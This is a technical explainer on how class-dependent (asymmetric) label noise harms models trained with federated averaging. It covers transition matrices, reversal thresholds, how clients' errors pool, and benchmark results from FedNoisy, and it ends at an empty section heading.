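# Asymmetric label noise in federated learning: how it harms the shared model and how to defend against it

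## Federated training, uneven data and wrong labels

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people and institutions who collected it. These participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy, but never the data, to a central server, which merges the copies into one shared model. Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". The noise is asymmetric when the errors depend on the true class, for example when cats are often labeled as dogs but dogs are rarely labeled as cats. Nobody in a federated project can look through all the data for such mistakes, as somebody could in an ordinary project.

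McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since typed text and personal photographs are useful for training but private. Federated learning also suits organisations. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* that privacy laws such as the European GDPR and the American HIPAA can make it impractical or unlawful to gather personal records in one place.

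### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and the standard recipe for a round is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from the same 2016 paper. The server first sends the current model, which is just a long list of numbers θ, to all the clients or to a random fraction of them. Client k then trains this model on its own n_k samples. It computes a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions lie from the recorded labels, and nudges the numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. It may go through its data once in a round, or five or twenty times. It then uploads the resulting model θ_k, and the server takes a weighted average over the M clients that took part:

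θ_new = (n_1/n)·θ_1 + (n_2/n)·θ_2 + … + (n_M/n)·θ_M, where n = n_1 + n_2 + … + n_M.

The next round begins from θ_new.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually doesn't produce a useful model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the result performed badly. But when the two networks started from the same weights and trained on different data, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. The broadcast at the start of each FedAvg round gives clients this common starting point.

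The weights in the formula depend only on how much data a client has. If a hospital holds 9,000 scans and a clinic 1,000, the hospital's model counts for nine tenths of the average, no matter how carelessly its staff labelled them.

FedAvg lets clients take many training steps between averages, because communication is slow compared with computation on the device. During those steps, each client's model fits that client's own data more closely, including any wrong labels. If every client instead took a single step on all its data, the average would equal one step on the pooled data, and a wrong label would do the same harm as in a central dataset.

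### Uneven data

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample comes independently from the same distribution. Federated data is usually non-IID because its distribution differs from client to client. The most important difference here is in the class prior π_k(c), the share of true class c in client k's data. In an example from Jimenez and colleagues, one client has 80% cats and 20% dogs while another has 30% cats and 70% dogs. Real medical data differs in this way too. *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for federated learning with wrong labels, mentions that the balance between two forms of glaucoma differs between Asian, African and Hispanic populations, so eye clinics in different places will hold different mixtures of the two.

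Few public datasets are already divided among real clients, so researchers split a single dataset among simulated ones. Very often they use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. They usually make the split uneven in one of two ways.

The Dirichlet split, one way to divide data unevenly among clients, appears in 27% of the papers that Jimenez and colleagues surveyed. A Dirichlet distribution generates random lists of shares that add up to 1, and its parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew one such list for each of 100 clients and gave the client 500 CIFAR-10 images in those proportions. All clients get the same mixture of classes as α grows very large, and each client gets a single class as α approaches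 zero. In their version with ten classes, the chance that two images picked at random from one client share a class is (1 + α/10)/(1 + α), which is 11% at α = 100, 55% at α = 1 and 92% at α = 0.1.

Papers define α differently, so its values are not directly comparable. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes. Liang and colleagues instead draw each client's share of each class, and they use the full α for every client. With ten classes and ten clients, an α of 1 in the first convention corresponds to about 0.1 in the second. Clients also end up with different amounts of data under the second convention.

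The other way is to fix the number of classes per client. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had examples of only two digits. They called this split "pathological" and meant it as a stress test. Liang and colleagues assigned each client a set number of classes, three in their default CIFAR-10 setting, and divided each class equally among the clients that held it.

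Both methods vary only the mix of classes, so every simulated client draws its cat pictures from the same source. This is easier than real federated training, where hospitals use different scanners and people own different cameras. Still, uneven classes alone lower the shared model's accuracy, even when every label is correct.

### Describing the errors

A noise transition matrix describes how often samples of each class are mislabelled as each other class. For client k, the entry T_k(j|c) is the probability that a sample of true class c is labelled j. Each row corresponds to one true class and sums to 1, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label.

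Take four classes and a noise rate ε, the share of wrong labels, of 30%. Under symmetric noise the errors spread evenly over all the other classes. With C classes, each wrong label then has probability ε/(C − 1), here 0.10:

| True class | automobile | truck | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| truck | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| cat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
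| dog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Under pair flip, all the wrong labels of a class go to one other class:

| True class | automobile | truck | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In this table the classes swap in pairs. Many experiments instead relabel examples of each class as the next class on the list, which is easy to program but produces unlikely errors, such as labeling trucks as cats. Researchers often use "asymmetric noise" to mean only pair flip, as Liang and colleagues do. More broadly, the term covers any matrix in which the rate or target of the errors depends on the true class.

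Real annotators produce something in between. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label the CIFAR-10 training images afresh, and they describe the resulting matrices as a mixture. Most errors go to one or a few similar classes, and a thin, roughly even scatter covers the rest. Trucks and automobiles changed places about 25 to 30% of the time, and animals mostly turned into other animals. A matrix of that shape, with illustrative figures, could look like this:

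| True class | automobile | truck | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| truck | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| cat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| dog | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

With a matrix like this, a client's noise rate ε_k also depends on its class prior, because ε_k is the sum over classes of π_k(c)·(1 − T_k(c|c)). Suppose one client's data is 80% vehicles and 20% pets, and another's is the reverse, with each group split evenly between its two classes. The first client has about 26% wrong labels and the second about 14%, even though their annotators mislabel each class at the same rates.

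### Errors that differ by client, and by image

Annotators at different clients may have different labelling habits. The simplest simulation assumes the same habits everywhere and corrupts the whole dataset with one noise matrix before dividing it among the clients. Liang and colleagues call this globalised noise. In their localised version, each client draws its own noise rate, by default between 30 and 50%, and a label can change only to another class that the client holds. They reason that a dentist may confuse two dental diseases but is unlikely to diagnose lung cancer.

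Clients can also differ in which wrong labels they assign. Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, flipped 40% of the labels at each of 20 clients but gave each client its own target classes. These ranged from one wrong class per true class (pair flip) to all the wrong classes (symmetric noise). On CIFAR-10, 9 of the 20 clients had a single target for each class. In the pooled data, however, the most common wrong label for a class received on average only 33% of that class's flipped labels, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, only 8%. The pooled matrix is an average of the clients' matrices, weighted for each class by how many samples of it each client has, so it spreads out errors that are concentrated on different targets at different clients. A server that estimated one matrix for all clients would therefore get a diffuse noise pattern and miss the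 single targets at almost half of them.

All these matrices rest on the assumption that label noise is class-dependent, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on the image's true class. Noise is instance-dependent when the particular image also matters, for example if blurry trucks are mislabeled as automobiles more often than sharp ones. To test which description fits human errors, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each true class into five clusters by appearance, measured how the labels flipped within each cluster, and compared the result with artificial noise generated from the same overall matrix. Unlike the artificial noise, the human noise varied between clusters, and a statistical test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 10⁻³⁶. This is strong evidence that human errors depend on the particular image, though it doesn't show how large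 the effect is. A transition matrix is therefore an approximation even when every entry is right.

### Where wrong labels come from

Non-expert annotators are the best-measured source of wrong labels. For CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues had three workers label each of 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. A single worker's label was wrong 17 to 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced the error rate to 9%. The 40% error rate often quoted for this dataset (40.21%) comes from its "worst" label set, which uses a wrong label for every image that at least one worker got wrong. Workers did make these mistakes, but the selection inflates their frequency. CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes and one worker per image, has an error rate of 40.20% without such selection. Some of its errors are debatable. For example, workers tended to label a photograph of a man holding a flatfish "man", but the official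 label is "flatfish".

Text from the web is a second source of wrong labels. For *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015) collected a million pictures of clothes from shopping sites and took each label from keywords in the seller's description. The dataset is now known as Clothing1M. In a sample checked by hand, 61.54% of labels were correct, so about 38.5% were wrong (Liang and colleagues list 39.46%, which does not match the original figure). The errors are highly asymmetric. The keywords labeled about 62% of true sweaters as "knitwear" and only 26% as "sweater", but labeled at most about 1% of true knitwear as "sweater".

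In federated learning, each client labels data by its own routine. McMahan and colleagues proposed inferring labels from phone users' behaviour, such as which photos they delete, but a person may delete a photo only to free storage space. Hospitals annotate their own images, and Liang and colleagues expect more misdiagnoses where medical resources are scarce. The benchmark *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes systematic errors alongside synthetic noise and human mistakes. Some clients may also mislabel data on purpose, which calls for different defences.

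Experiments with CIFAR-10N or Clothing1M split centrally collected labels among simulated clients, so they test real labeling mistakes but not real differences between clients. Peng and colleagues note that, in the CIFAR sets, the same human confusions recur at every client.

### Memorisation, and why nobody can clean the data centrally

Wrong labels are harmful partly because neural networks memorise them, meaning that they fit the wrong labels, typically after fitting the correct ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share. With noisy labels this produces two phases, which *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes in a review of earlier work. Early on, the correctly labelled samples dominate the training signal,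 and the network often predicts the true class even for samples with wrong labels. Later it fits the wrong labels too and loses that accuracy. Averaging over clients does not prevent this. On CIFAR-100, models that Peng and colleagues trained with FedAvg reproduced 59.2% of the wrong labels in their own training data, against 0.6% of the wrong labels in data they had not trained on. Wei and colleagues observed that networks memorised human labelling mistakes more readily than artificial ones, probably because people mislabel images that really are misleading.

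Correcting labels in a central dataset is laborious but straightforward. The owner can have several people label each image and take a vote, or pay experts to review the suspicious cases. Clothing1M's creators corrected 72,409 labels by hand. In federated learning, the server holds only models. Keeping the images and labels with the clients protects their privacy but also prevents the server from inspecting label quality, as *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) points out. *Federated learning with noisy labels* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that each annotate their own scans. Even if an outside expert could easily spot the errors, the scans cannot leave the hospital.

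That leaves the checking to the clients, but a client can't easily do it. It may have little data, and if its staff always confuse the same two diseases, its own records will contain no evidence of the mistake. Excluding unreliable clients also discards their correct labels, which may include most of the examples of a rare class when data is uneven. The server may not know which clients to exclude. FedAvg does not require it to know which client sent each update, and McMahan and colleagues suggested removing that information in transit to protect the clients' privacy.

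## How class-dependent errors shift what the shared model learns

A classifier trained on wrong labels learns to predict the recorded labels, which may differ from the true classes. With enough data, its output for an image approaches the probability that an annotator would give the image each label. The harm depends on which classes get mislabeled as which, as well as on how many labels are wrong. This is easiest to see in a single pool of data with two classes.

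### Two classes

Let class 1 be cats and class 0 be dogs, and let η be the true probability that a given image shows a cat. It is close to 0 or 1 for a clear photograph and near 1/2 for a very blurry one. Annotators label a dog as a cat with probability ρ0 and a cat as a dog with probability ρ1. An image can get the label "cat" in two ways: it shows a cat and the annotator is right, or it shows a dog and the annotator is wrong. Adding the two gives the observed probability:

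η_obs = (1 − ρ1)·η + ρ0·(1 − η) = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)·η + ρ0

The best classifier for the true classes answers "cat" when η is above 1/2. A model that has learned the recorded labels answers "cat" when η_obs is above 1/2, which means

η > (1/2 − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives this shifted threshold, which holds when ρ0 + ρ1 is less than 1. If the two rates sum to 1, the labels contain no information about the images. If they sum to more than 1, a "cat" label is evidence that the image shows a dog.

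Suppose annotators label 40% of cats as dogs but never label dogs as cats. The threshold is then 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, so the model predicts "cat" only when the odds of a cat are at least 5 to 1. If annotators instead mislabel 20% of each class, the threshold is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, the correct value. Both datasets have 20% wrong labels if cats and dogs are equally common.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using a single measurement, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around 0 for dogs and around 2 for cats. With equal numbers of each, the best classifier correctly identifies 84% of each. Raising the predicted probability required to label an animal a cat from 0.5 to 0.83 lowers the share of cats recognised to 58% and raises the share of dogs to 96%, so overall accuracy drops to 77%. Label errors of 20% in each direction leave overall accuracy at 84%, given unlimited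 data. The effect is greater for rare classes. If only one animal in ten is a cat, the same shift in threshold cuts the share of cats recognised from 46% to 18%.

The model still ranks the images correctly from least to most cat-like, because η_obs rises with η. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) therefore treats choosing the threshold as the whole problem. Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct the threshold. Natarajan and colleagues do so by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently in the loss, which has the same effect as setting the threshold on the observed probability to (1 + ρ0 − ρ1)/2, or 0.3 in the one-sided example.

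The error rates are usually unknown and can rarely be determined from the labels alone. For example, even the most cat-like images might have the label "cat" only 60% of the time. The right threshold for predicting "cat" is 0.3 if annotators mislabel 40% of cats, but 0.5 if every label is correct and the images really are ambiguous. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that labels alone don't determine the error rates in most classification problems, with exceptions such as two equally common classes. A defence that estimates these rates therefore needs a further assumption or some trusted labels.

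### More than two classes

With C classes, the observed probability of label j for an image is the sum over true classes c of T(j|c)·η_c, where η_c is the true probability of class c for that image. For a perfectly clear image of class c, this sum is just T(j|c), so the model predicts the label with the largest entry in row c of the noise transition matrix.

So the model can still learn the correct answer for clear images as long as the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label Noise* that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Under symmetric noise, the correct label remains the most common until ε reaches (C − 1)/C, which is 90% for ten classes. Under pair flip, the single wrong label becomes more common than the correct one once ε passes 50%, however many classes there are. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022) also covered the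 cases in between in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. If the errors spread evenly over s wrong classes, the correct label stops being the most common at s/(s + 1), which is 67% for two wrong classes and 83% for five.

The condition applies to each class separately, so a class can be reversed even when the overall noise rate is moderate. In Clothing1M, the dataset of shop photographs, most true sweaters have the label "knitwear", so even an ideal model trained on it would label a typical sweater as knitwear. In CIFAR-100N, according to Peng and colleagues, 25 of the 100 classes have the correct label less than half the time. Those classes are not necessarily reversed, because a correct label with a 40% share is still the most common if every wrong label has a smaller share.

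The most likely label for an ambiguous image can change well before the noise rate reaches the reversal point. Suppose annotators swap cats with dogs 30% of the time, and deer with horses equally often. A blurry image has a true probability of 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for deer and 0.15 for horse. The observed probability of "cat" is 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315, and that of "deer" is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.325. Deer becomes the most likely label because it gains labels from horse, while cat loses labels to dog and gets none back. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with C classes, only symmetric noise below (C − 1)/C leaves the most likely label unchanged for every possible distribution of images.

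In theory, accuracy on clear images should hold steady up to the reversal point and then collapse. Ordinary networks do worse because they memorise wrong labels. In Oyen and colleagues' centralised CIFAR-10 experiments from 2022, where each class had a single wrong target, a plain network reached 78% accuracy at 20% noise, 59% at 40% and 35% at 60%. With CleanLab, a program that removes suspicious labels before the final training, accuracy was 88% at 20% noise and 83% at 40%, but only 22% at 60%. With five wrong targets per class, CleanLab still gave 82% at 60% noise. The predicted collapse was clear only after a defence had removed much of the damage from memorisation. Defences of this kind are limited by the reversal point, because a filter that relies on the majority label will keep the wrong labels once they are the majority.

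All these thresholds assume that errors depend only on the class. If errors cluster on particular images, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones among those images at a much lower overall error rate. Oyen and colleagues showed this on artificial data. When they concentrated the flipped labels on the clearest examples, far from the boundaries between classes, accuracy fell noticeably at a noise rate of just 10%.

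### Pooling the clients' errors

In a federation, each client k has its own matrix T_k. Take a sample of true class c from the combined data. It comes from client k with probability P(client k | class c), and that client labels it j with probability T_k(j|c). Summing over clients gives the pooled transition matrix:

T_pool(j|c) = Σ_k P(client k | class c)·T_k(j|c)

P(client k | class c) = n_k·π_k(c) / Σ_m n_m·π_m(c)

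The second line is client k's share of all samples of class c. A model that perfectly fits the combined labels behaves as if one annotator with the matrix T_pool had labelled every sample.

Peng and colleagues derive this matrix by assuming that each client's errors depend only on the true class and that images of a class look alike at every client. Without the second assumption, the model might learn to distinguish images by client. For example, if one hospital's scanner leaves a faint tint, the model can learn that hospital's mistakes for tinted scans and another hospital's for the rest, and the average matrix then describes neither hospital's mistakes.

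Suppose a federation has 1,000 cats, and one client labels 40% of its cats as dogs while everybody else labels correctly. If that client holds 900 of the cats, it contributes 360 wrong labels and the pooled flip rate is 36%. If it holds 100, it contributes 40 wrong labels and the pooled rate is 4%. By the two-class formula, the threshold for "cat" is 0.78 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, although the client's own error rate is the same in both.

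A client's own noise rate can therefore be a poor measure of the damage it does. Suppose the client with 900 cats also has 8,100 correctly labelled images of other things. Only 4% of its labels are wrong, but it causes the 36% pooled flip rate. A client with 100 cats and nothing else has 40% wrong labels and causes the 4% rate. Ranking these clients by noise rate would make the less harmful one look worse. *FedFixer* (Ji, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) accordingly calls label noise homogeneous only if clients share the same data distribution and the same transition matrix.

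The pooled matrix also helps interpret experiments with extreme noise rates. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), a federated study of eye scans, relabels one diagnosis as another in one of its datasets at rates from 40 to 90%, but only at noisy clients, which make up 60 to 90% of the federation depending on the set-up. If all clients held equally many scans of the affected class, an 80% flip rate at 60% of them would give a pooled rate of 48%, just short of reversal. The same flip rate at 90% of clients would give 72%, so most scans with that diagnosis would be mislabeled.

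### When errors cancel out and when they add up

Clients' labeling errors can dilute one another when each client favors a different wrong class. Suppose three clients hold equal numbers of cat images and each mislabels 60% of them, the first always as dogs, the second as deer and the third as frogs. Most cats at each client have the same wrong label, so a model trained on one client's data alone would get cats wrong. In the pooled data, however, 40% of cats are labeled correctly and each wrong label covers only 20%, so "cat" is still the most common label. If all three clients mislabeled cats as dogs instead, 60% of the pooled cats would be labeled "dog" and the shared model would learn the mistake. With M equal clients that each choose a different wrong class, the correct label loses its lead when the error rate reaches M/(M + 1), the same reversal point as when a single client spreads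 its errors evenly over M classes.

This happened in the pooled CIFAR data that Peng and colleagues built from clients with different targets. On average, the most common wrong label covered only about 13% of a class on CIFAR-10 and 3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 60% for the correct label. Their federated models repeated 4.9% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 images they had not trained on, and even fewer on CIFAR-100.

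Human mistakes dilute less because the same pairs of classes look alike to everybody. On the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, at a similar noise rate, such models repeated 13.0% and 12.4% of the wrong labels. Part of this gap may come from the images, since people mislabel the confusing ones, but a controlled test on CIFAR-10 that changed only the flip targets also found a gap in the same direction.

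Dilution also requires that several clients hold the class. Under a strongly uneven split, one client may hold nearly all the cat examples, and its errors then pass into the pool almost unchanged. Adding clients does not help if the new ones have no cat examples.

### What several local passes change

So far we have treated the shared model as an ideal fit to the combined labels. FedAvg optimizes for that fit only when clients take a single step per round. When they take many, the server averages models fitted to different data, and the average is generally not the best fit to the combined data.

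A model with a single number θ shows how this changes the weight of a client's mistakes. Let θ be the model's estimate of how often a cat has the label "dog". Two clients have 1,000 images each. Client A holds 900 cats and labels them all correctly, while client B holds 100 and labels 40% as dogs. With squared error averaged over all of a client's images, client k's loss is, up to a constant,

½·π_k(cat)·(θ − t_k)²,

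where t_k is its flip rate. The best fit to the pool is the pooled flip rate, 4%.

With a step size of 0.1, each step takes client A 9% of the way towards its own answer of 0, and client B only 1% of the way towards 40%, because few of its images are cats. If the server averages after every step, these pulls balance at 4%. If both clients keep going, A soon arrives and has nowhere further to go, while B continues. FedAvg then settles at a different value:

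| Local steps per round | Value of θ at which FedAvg settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 50 | 11.4% |
| 500 | 19.9% |

In the limit of long local training, the estimate is 20%, the plain average of 0 and 40%, because each client is weighted by its share of all images instead of its share of the cats. Here, that multiplies the careless client's influence by five. The same process can also lower the estimate. If the careless client held the 900 cats instead, the estimate would fall from 36% to 20%.

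In real networks, all classes share most of the parameters. A client with dogs and no cats can reduce its loss by making "cat" less likely for every image, because it has no cat images on which this would increase the loss. Several local passes strengthen that bias, and if the dataset is small, they also give the network more opportunity to memorise individual wrong labels. If other clients label cats as dogs, their updates also make "cat" less likely, so uneven data and asymmetric noise reinforce each other. If only some clients take part in each round, the mixture of errors changes between rounds. Ji and colleagues report that heterogeneous label noise does more damage in federated than in centralised training on CIFAR-10, though that comparison does not separate these causes.

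### A linear bound on the damage

Ke, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning*, sought a general limit on the effect of wrong labels. They proved that the shared model's "generalisation error" is at most proportional to the amount of label noise. By this they mean the gap between the model's average loss on correct labels and its average loss on the clients' noisy labels. For a network trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the theorem is

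|L_clean − L_noisy| ≤ Ω · E[ Σ_k (n_k/n) Σ_j |P(true class j | x) − P_k(observed label j | x)| ].

Here E is the average over images x, and Ω is the largest size the network's raw output scores can reach. If every image has one clear class, the inner sum is twice the chance of a wrong label, and the right-hand side becomes 2Ωε.

The theorem covers any federated algorithm but assumes that all clients draw their images from the same distribution. Clients with different class priors violate this assumption, since a client with mostly cats has a different mixture of images from one with mostly trucks. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify in their experiments. For a common family of networks with L layers, they also replace Ω with an expression that grows with training, in proportion to t^(L+1)·E^((L+1)/2), where t is the number of rounds and E now stands for the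 amount of local training per round. For three layers, doubling the local training makes the bound four times as large.

In their 2022 experiments, the shared model's accuracy fell roughly linearly as label noise increased. In one experiment, two clients shared the MNIST handwritten digits equally, and each had between 0 and 90% of its labels flipped evenly to other digits. A straight-line fit explained 98% of the variation in accuracy. In other experiments, 4 or 15 clients trained on CIFAR-10 with up to 8% wrong labels, using FedAvg and two alternative algorithms. Accuracy again fell about linearly, but the decline became steeper beyond a certain noise level. Training loss also fell more slowly with more noise, and in the four-client runs test accuracy began to drop after 20 rounds, a sign of overfitting.

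These results do not establish a general linear law. Almost any smooth curve looks straight between 0 and 8% noise, and both sets of experiments used symmetric noise. Zhu and colleagues also added symmetric noise to MNIST, but they trained a small network centrally. Its accuracy stayed nearly flat until about 90% noise and then collapsed, as the reversal condition predicts. Differences in the networks, the length of training or the federated set-up could explain the disagreement.

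The theorem also does not imply that accuracy falls linearly, because it only limits how large the gap can get. Nor is the gap a direct measure of harm. A model that ignored every wrong label and confidently predicted the true classes would have a large gap, because its loss would be low on correct labels and high on noisy ones. The bound is also the same for pair flip and symmetric noise at the same ε, even though at 60% noise with ten classes, pair flip reverses every class and symmetric noise reverses none. The bound can also be very loose, as Ke and colleagues caution. If raw scores reach 10, 20% noise allows a gap of 4, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

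Zhu and colleagues proved that when the recorded labels may favour a wrong class for a share q of images, no method that sees only those labels can guarantee an excess error rate below q·(C − 1)/C across all such problems, where C is the number of classes. Their result also shows how much more data is needed when noise leaves the best answer unchanged. With two classes and 20% errors each way, the gap between the observed probability and 1/2 shrinks to 60% of its true size, so a worst-case guarantee of the same strength needs about 2.8 times as much data, which is a real burden for clients with few samples.

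Zhu and colleagues estimated q at no more than about 4% for the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, 40% of which are wrong. This figure is approximate because they got it by comparing the predictions of simple classifiers trained on correct and on noisy labels. But it suggests that even with these labels, the right class is the most likely label for the great majority of images, and that most of the accuracy a network loses by training on them is due to limited data and memorisation.

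## How much accuracy is lost when nothing is done

Two benchmarks measure the accuracy of plain FedAvg with no defense against wrong labels. FedNoisy (Liang et al., 2023) trains ten clients for a very long time, while FNBench (Jiang et al., 2025) trains a hundred small clients briefly. In both, accuracy is much lower when the classes are unevenly spread, but their results partly conflict on which kind of label noise is worse.

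### FedNoisy

Liang and colleagues divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images among ten clients in four ways: evenly, with three classes per client, by a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1, and into portions of very different sizes with the same mix of classes. They tested each split with correct labels, with symmetric noise and with pair flip. The noise was either globalised, with 40% of all labels corrupted before the split, or localised, with 30 to 50% of each client's labels corrupted after the split and only among the client's own classes. The clients trained VGG-16, a standard image network, for 500 rounds with five passes over their data per round.

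The table gives accuracy in percent on correctly labelled test images, averaged over the last ten rounds and three repetitions.

| Labels | Even split | Three classes per client | Dirichlet 0.1 | Uneven sizes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8 | 73.1 | 78.7 | 91.3 |
| Symmetric, globalised | 65.0 | 33.0 | 30.4 | 64.3 |
| Pair flip, globalised | 57.8 | 44.1 | 42.0 | 57.1 |
| Symmetric, localised | 65.5 | 17.3 | 26.1 | 62.9 |
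| Pair flip, localised | 58.4 | 26.5 | 39.5 | 54.8 |

On even data, globalised symmetric noise lowers accuracy by 26 points and pair flip by 33. Pair flip is usually the more harmful of the two in centralised training as well. With three classes per client, symmetric noise is more harmful, lowering accuracy by 40 points against 29 for pair flip. Under the Dirichlet split, symmetric noise lowers it by 48 points and pair flip by 37. Pair flip does roughly the same damage on even and uneven data, while symmetric noise does far more damage on uneven data.

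The Dirichlet results varied by about six points between repetitions, so a single comparison on that split is weak evidence. But symmetric noise was worse than pair flip in both class-skewed splits at every noise rate from 10 to 60%. It was also worse in both splits on three other datasets. On MNIST with three classes per client, accuracy was 39% under symmetric noise and 53% under pair flip, while on even data it was 71% and 62%. The ranking did not reverse on CIFAR-100, because pair flip was already very slightly milder on even data.

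On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, symmetric noise reduced accuracy to 19.59% in both class-skewed splits. The digit 1 makes up the same share of the test set (5,099 of 26,032 images), so the shared model apparently labeled every image "1". Even without noise, accuracy on these splits was only 41% and 47%, compared with 96% on data split evenly.

The losses on even data are also larger than the noise alone would explain. At a 40% noise rate the correct label is still the most common one for every class, and the small network that Zhu and colleagues trained centrally on MNIST lost almost no accuracy at that rate. FedNoisy's MNIST model fell from 99% to 71% accuracy. The most likely reason for these larger losses is that FedNoisy trained for 2,500 passes without stopping early, which gives a network ample time to memorise wrong labels.

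### Why symmetric noise becomes worse on uneven data

Under globalised noise, the pooled labels contain the same errors no matter how the data is divided, so the reversal must come from clients training separately on uneven portions.

Liang and colleagues tentatively attribute the reversal to class imbalance. Their fourth split supports this, because the reversal does not appear when clients differ greatly in size but have the same class mix. This result helps show when the reversal happens, but not why imbalance would reduce accuracy more under symmetric noise than under pair flip.

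The paper doesn't specify whether it splits images among clients by true class or by recorded label, and this might matter. If it splits by true class, the labels on a client's three classes of images cover all ten classes under symmetric noise, but at most six under pair flip. If it splits by recorded label, a client with three labels holds images from all ten true classes under symmetric noise and from at most six under pair flip. Either way, symmetric noise brings more foreign classes into each client's data than pair flip does.

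The localised results suggest this is not the main cause. In that setting, the data is split among clients before noise is added, and wrong labels stay among each client's own classes. Symmetric noise is still worse, with 17.3% accuracy against 26.5% for pair-flip noise when each client has three classes. However, this comparison may understate the harm of pair-flip noise, because clients with different classes must often flip a given class to different targets, so their errors partly dilute one another in the pool.

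Another possible explanation is that a pair-flip label carries more information about the image. Under pair flip, an image labeled "dog" belongs to one of two classes, whereas under symmetric noise it could belong to any of ten. With ten equally common classes, a correct label carries 3.3 bits of information about the true class. At a noise rate of 40%, a pair-flip label still carries 2.4 bits and a symmetric one only 1.1. This advantage may matter little on even data, because every client has examples of all ten classes and can average out scattered errors but not a consistent wrong alternative. A model trained on uneven data has trouble getting an image into even roughly the right group, and the extra information could help with that.

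If this is right, the pair-flip models' mistakes on uneven data should mostly be predictions of the class that the noise substitutes for the true one. A confusion matrix would show whether they are, but neither benchmark publishes one or reports accuracy by class. The averages could therefore hide a few classes that the models hardly ever recognise.

### Higher noise rates

Liang and colleagues also varied the globalised noise rate on CIFAR-10:

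| Noise rate | Symmetric, even | Symmetric, three classes | Pair flip, even | Pair flip, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.8 | 73.1 | 90.8 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 85.9 | 59.4 | 86.2 | 62.9 |
| 20% | 80.7 | 49.2 | 80.0 | 55.4 |
| 30% | 73.9 | 40.6 | 70.2 | 49.9 |
| 40% | 65.0 | 33.0 | 57.8 | 44.1 |
| 50% | 53.5 | 26.3 | 44.3 | 39.4 |
| 60% | 39.9 | 20.6 | 31.1 | 35.0 |

A little noise does much more harm when data is split unevenly across clients. The first 10% of symmetric noise lowers accuracy by 5 points on the even split and by 14 points with three classes per client. At high noise rates, accuracy falls faster on the even split.

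As label noise increases, the accuracy gap between even and uneven data first widens and then narrows. With correct labels, accuracy is 20% lower in relative terms on the three-class split than on the even split. Under symmetric noise, this relative gap grows to 51% at a noise rate of 50%, then shrinks to 41% at a rate of 70%. Under pair flip, it peaks at 31% at a noise rate of 20%, and by a rate of 60% the model trained on uneven data is more accurate, at 35.0% against 31.1%.

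A noise rate of 60% is past the reversal point for pair flip, so a model that learns the labels well gets most images wrong. The model trained on uneven data probably scores higher because it has learned the labels less well, so its higher score isn't evidence that uneven data protects against label noise. Under symmetric noise, the gap narrows partly because both models are approaching 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

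Liang and colleagues conclude from these slopes that a project should concentrate on label noise when the noise rate is low and on uneven data when it is high. But a slope measures only the benefit of removing a little noise, and the priorities would reverse if either problem could be removed completely. At 10% symmetric noise with three classes per client, correcting every label would raise accuracy by 14 points, and evening out the classes would raise it by 26. At 60% noise, the gains would be 53 points from correcting the labels and 19 from evening out the classes. Real remedies are only partial, so the better choice depends on how much of each problem the available methods can remove.

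### Noise that differs between clients

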